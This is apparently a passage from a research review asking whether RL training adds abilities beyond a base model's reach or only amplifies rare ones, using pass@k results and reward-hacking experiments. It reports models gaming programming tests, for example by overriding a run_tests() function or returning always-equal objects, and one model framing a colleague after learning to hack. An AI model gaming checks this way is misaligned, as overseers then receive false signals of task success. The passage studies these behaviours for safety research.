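At large k, pass@k can count lucky guesses as ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts and is almost certain to find it within 8,192. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25 and 4 of 6. Guessing probably does not explain the main result, but it could matter in comparisons with thousands of attempts. In one such comparison, Wu and colleagues found that the base model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 at k = 8,192 and ProRL 83.3%, a difference of three problems.

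Pass@k also cannot show whether a model has learned a new way to solve a problem that the base model could already solve. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models to combine numbers into an expression with a given value. Training helped them with longer problems and unseen forms of expression, but the pass@k scores did not make this clear.

Other tests of whether training can combine skills gave conflicting results. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found that they usually failed when a problem required two together. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models to solve problems with three to five parts if they had already seen examples of two-part problems. Models that hadn't seen those examples did not improve, even though they had each of the necessary skills. By analogy, training may produce an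 exploit that chains several familiar steps if the model has already seen shorter chains, though neither study tested exploits.

Tasks that need a sequence of actions are a harder case. A search agent asked for the nationality of a film's director must identify the director before it can search for the nationality, and repeated one-search attempts cannot replace that second search. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each. On 100 questions of this type, with 64 attempts of up to five searches, the trained agent solved five that the base model missed and failed one that the base model solved.

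That is weak evidence of new ability. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not part of training, the agent gained three and lost three. Zhai and colleagues also found that training mainly favored strategies the base model already used, especially better ways of drawing on the retrieved text. Their argument about sequences does not rule out best-of-n for agents if each attempt can take as many actions as in training.

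*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for another search agent, which did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. But reweighting could easily produce this. If training raises the chance of success on each attempt from 10% to 60%, pass@2 is 84%, while the base model's pass@16 is 81%. Testing whether training added a new ability requires a much larger k.

### Hacks described before training

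In experiments on reward hacking in more realistic training, researchers often tell the model about the hacks first. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack Anthropic's programming environments then misbehaved in unrelated tests. The models already knew about the hacks from their prompts or from synthetic documents added to their training data. The experiment therefore shows what happens once a model starts to use a known hack, but not whether the model would have discovered the hack during training without being told about it.

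*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models on programming problems that had three loopholes. The roughly 70,000 documents were imitation news articles, blog posts and research papers.

| How the model learned of the hacks | Olmo models (7 and 32 billion parameters) | GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion parameters) |
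|---|---|---|
| The prompt described them and asked the model not to use them | Learned to hack in most runs | Learned to hack in most runs |
| Documents described them | Learned to hack | Did not learn to hack |
| Both | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

Before reinforcement learning, the documents had taught all the models about the hacks but mostly hadn't made the models more likely to use them, unless a prompt mildly encouraged it. A sample of ordinary size at that point might have given little warning about Olmo. A much larger sample might have shown that Olmo already hacked slightly more often than GPT-OSS, but nobody appears to have checked.

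Training on documents can also raise the hacking rate directly. In a separate experiment, Anthropic found that most of the change in hacking came within the first 64 steps of this training, or about 59 million tokens. In that case, sampling the model after the document training but before reinforcement learning could have revealed the change.

The misbehavior in unrelated tests is different because it is a side effect of changing the model. After learning to hack, one Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of a test designed to tempt it to do so. Best-of-n on programming problems cannot show this effect because it doesn't change the model. However, Golechha and colleagues found that misalignment varied widely between models and tests, and that in two models the documents alone had already increased it.

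### Hacks that no one described

In one benchmark of interventions, posted on a forum, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on programming problems. The grading program called a function, run_tests(), which a model could replace with its own. The prompt named the function but didn't mention the loophole. The models began exploiting the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and the trained models hacked about 79% of the test problems.

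The researchers regarded the hack as learned during training, because the base model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers. But training seems to have amplified a rare behavior that the base model already had. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 answers would have a 99% chance of containing at least one attempt, and training with batches of 256 answers would produce one about every four or five steps. Best-of-64 on a single prompt would usually miss the behavior, but a search across many prompts would not.

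The base model's samples would have been less useful for choosing a remedy. The researchers used a perfect monitor either to penalize hacks or to remove them from the updates. In best-of-n, the two rules have the same effect, because neither lets a hack be selected when an honest answer is available. In training, penalties kept hacking near 0%, but removal let it rise to 0.9%, probably because unsuccessful attempts to hack stayed in the training data and became more common. With imperfect monitors, most runs either avoided hacking altogether or ended with hacking rates of 40–60%, a difference that could not have been predicted from the base model's samples.

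Larger Qwen models were much harder to teach to hack in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit. It tried many forms of reinforcement learning on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but they learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that a weak test missed.

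After making little progress with reinforcement learning, EleutherAI tried the simpler approach of fine-tuning models on 13 kinds of exploit and testing them on the other 13. When asked to hack, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used about 25% of them, while Qwen used less than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models do not readily generalise a tendency to hack from one problem to another, which would fit their slow progress in reinforcement learning. That may also explain why the smaller Qwen model in the forum benchmark learned much faster, since every problem there had the same loophole and each success could reinforce the next.

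Sampling with a prompt that asks for hacks would have given a false alarm about Qwen, because it tests whether the model can hack, not whether it will. Sampling with the ordinary prompt would have been a fairer test, but EleutherAI did not report enough samples to show whether the exploits were absent or just rare. Fine-tuning mostly strengthened exploits that the models could already find when asked. A few exploits were exceptions, including replacing parts of a program with imitations, which both models managed only after fine-tuning.

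### Learning what the scorer accepts

The best evidence that training adds something to the base model comes from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. Its main experiment trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes that the prompt didn't mention. One loophole let a program return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. The researchers regularly showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might exploit them. Two other language models graded the replies.

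| Training step | What first passed its threshold |
|---|---|
| 27 | Judging whether a solution is correct |
| 47 | Predicting whether the tests would accept it |
| 103 | Explaining how to exploit the tests |
| 164 | Hacks in at least 25% of the model's own answers |

The model's assessment of the hacks also changed during training. At step 40, it defended 82% of the hacks it was shown as correct solutions. By step 200, it defended only 14% and identified 74% as wrong. Early hacks may therefore have been mistakes that happened to earn a reward, while later ones came with an understanding that the tests would accept a wrong answer.

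This understanding seems to affect the model's behaviour. When two loopholes were closed during training, the model switched to the third, and it became better at explaining that exploit 12 to 17 steps before it began to use it more. Removing the corresponding directions from the model's activations lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, with little effect on programming ability.

The understanding also lasted after the hacking had mostly stopped. At step 180, the researchers switched to a reward that only correct programs could earn, and the hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%. When they restored the flawed reward 80 steps later, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to reach that level the first time. Some of this speed could be due to the 3% of answers that were still hacks, because a rare behaviour can spread quickly once it is rewarded. In Prime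 Intellect's experiment, a word that began in 1.6% of stories appeared in half of them after 18 steps.

The same doubt applies to the prediction of future hacking. Among checkpoints with hacking rates below 5%, those that scored high on all three abilities averaged a 37% hacking rate 20 steps later, while low scorers averaged 5%. But the starting rates could be anywhere from near zero to almost 5%, so the high scorers may already have been hacking more often than the low scorers.

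The study does not establish how rare the exploits were at the start, because it reports no large sample from the untrained model. A best-of-n search might have found the programs themselves. The understanding was not entirely new either, since the researchers give about 15% as the honest baseline for showing all three abilities on a hack, compared with about 77% late in training. They describe training as amplifying the ability, though they also call it learned.

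### Rare behavior and accumulated ability

The clearest case of amplification is the run_tests() loophole, because the researchers measured its rate before training and found it high enough that sampling would readily find the loophole. Most of the gains in mathematics and most of EleutherAI's fine-tuning results are also consistent with amplification. The experiments with documents and prompts cannot test for it, because researchers supplied the hacks in advance.

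The best candidates for behaviour that training built are the problems that ProRL solved after its base model had failed thousands of times, the longer chains of skills in *Select and Improve*, and the growing ability to predict what a scorer accepts. None of these is a reward hack that emerged in training after researchers had failed to find it in a very large sample of the base model's answers, so it remains unproven that training discovers hacks beyond the base model's effective support. There is better evidence that training changes how reliably and deliberately a model uses the hacks it finds, which a sample of the base model's answers would not show.
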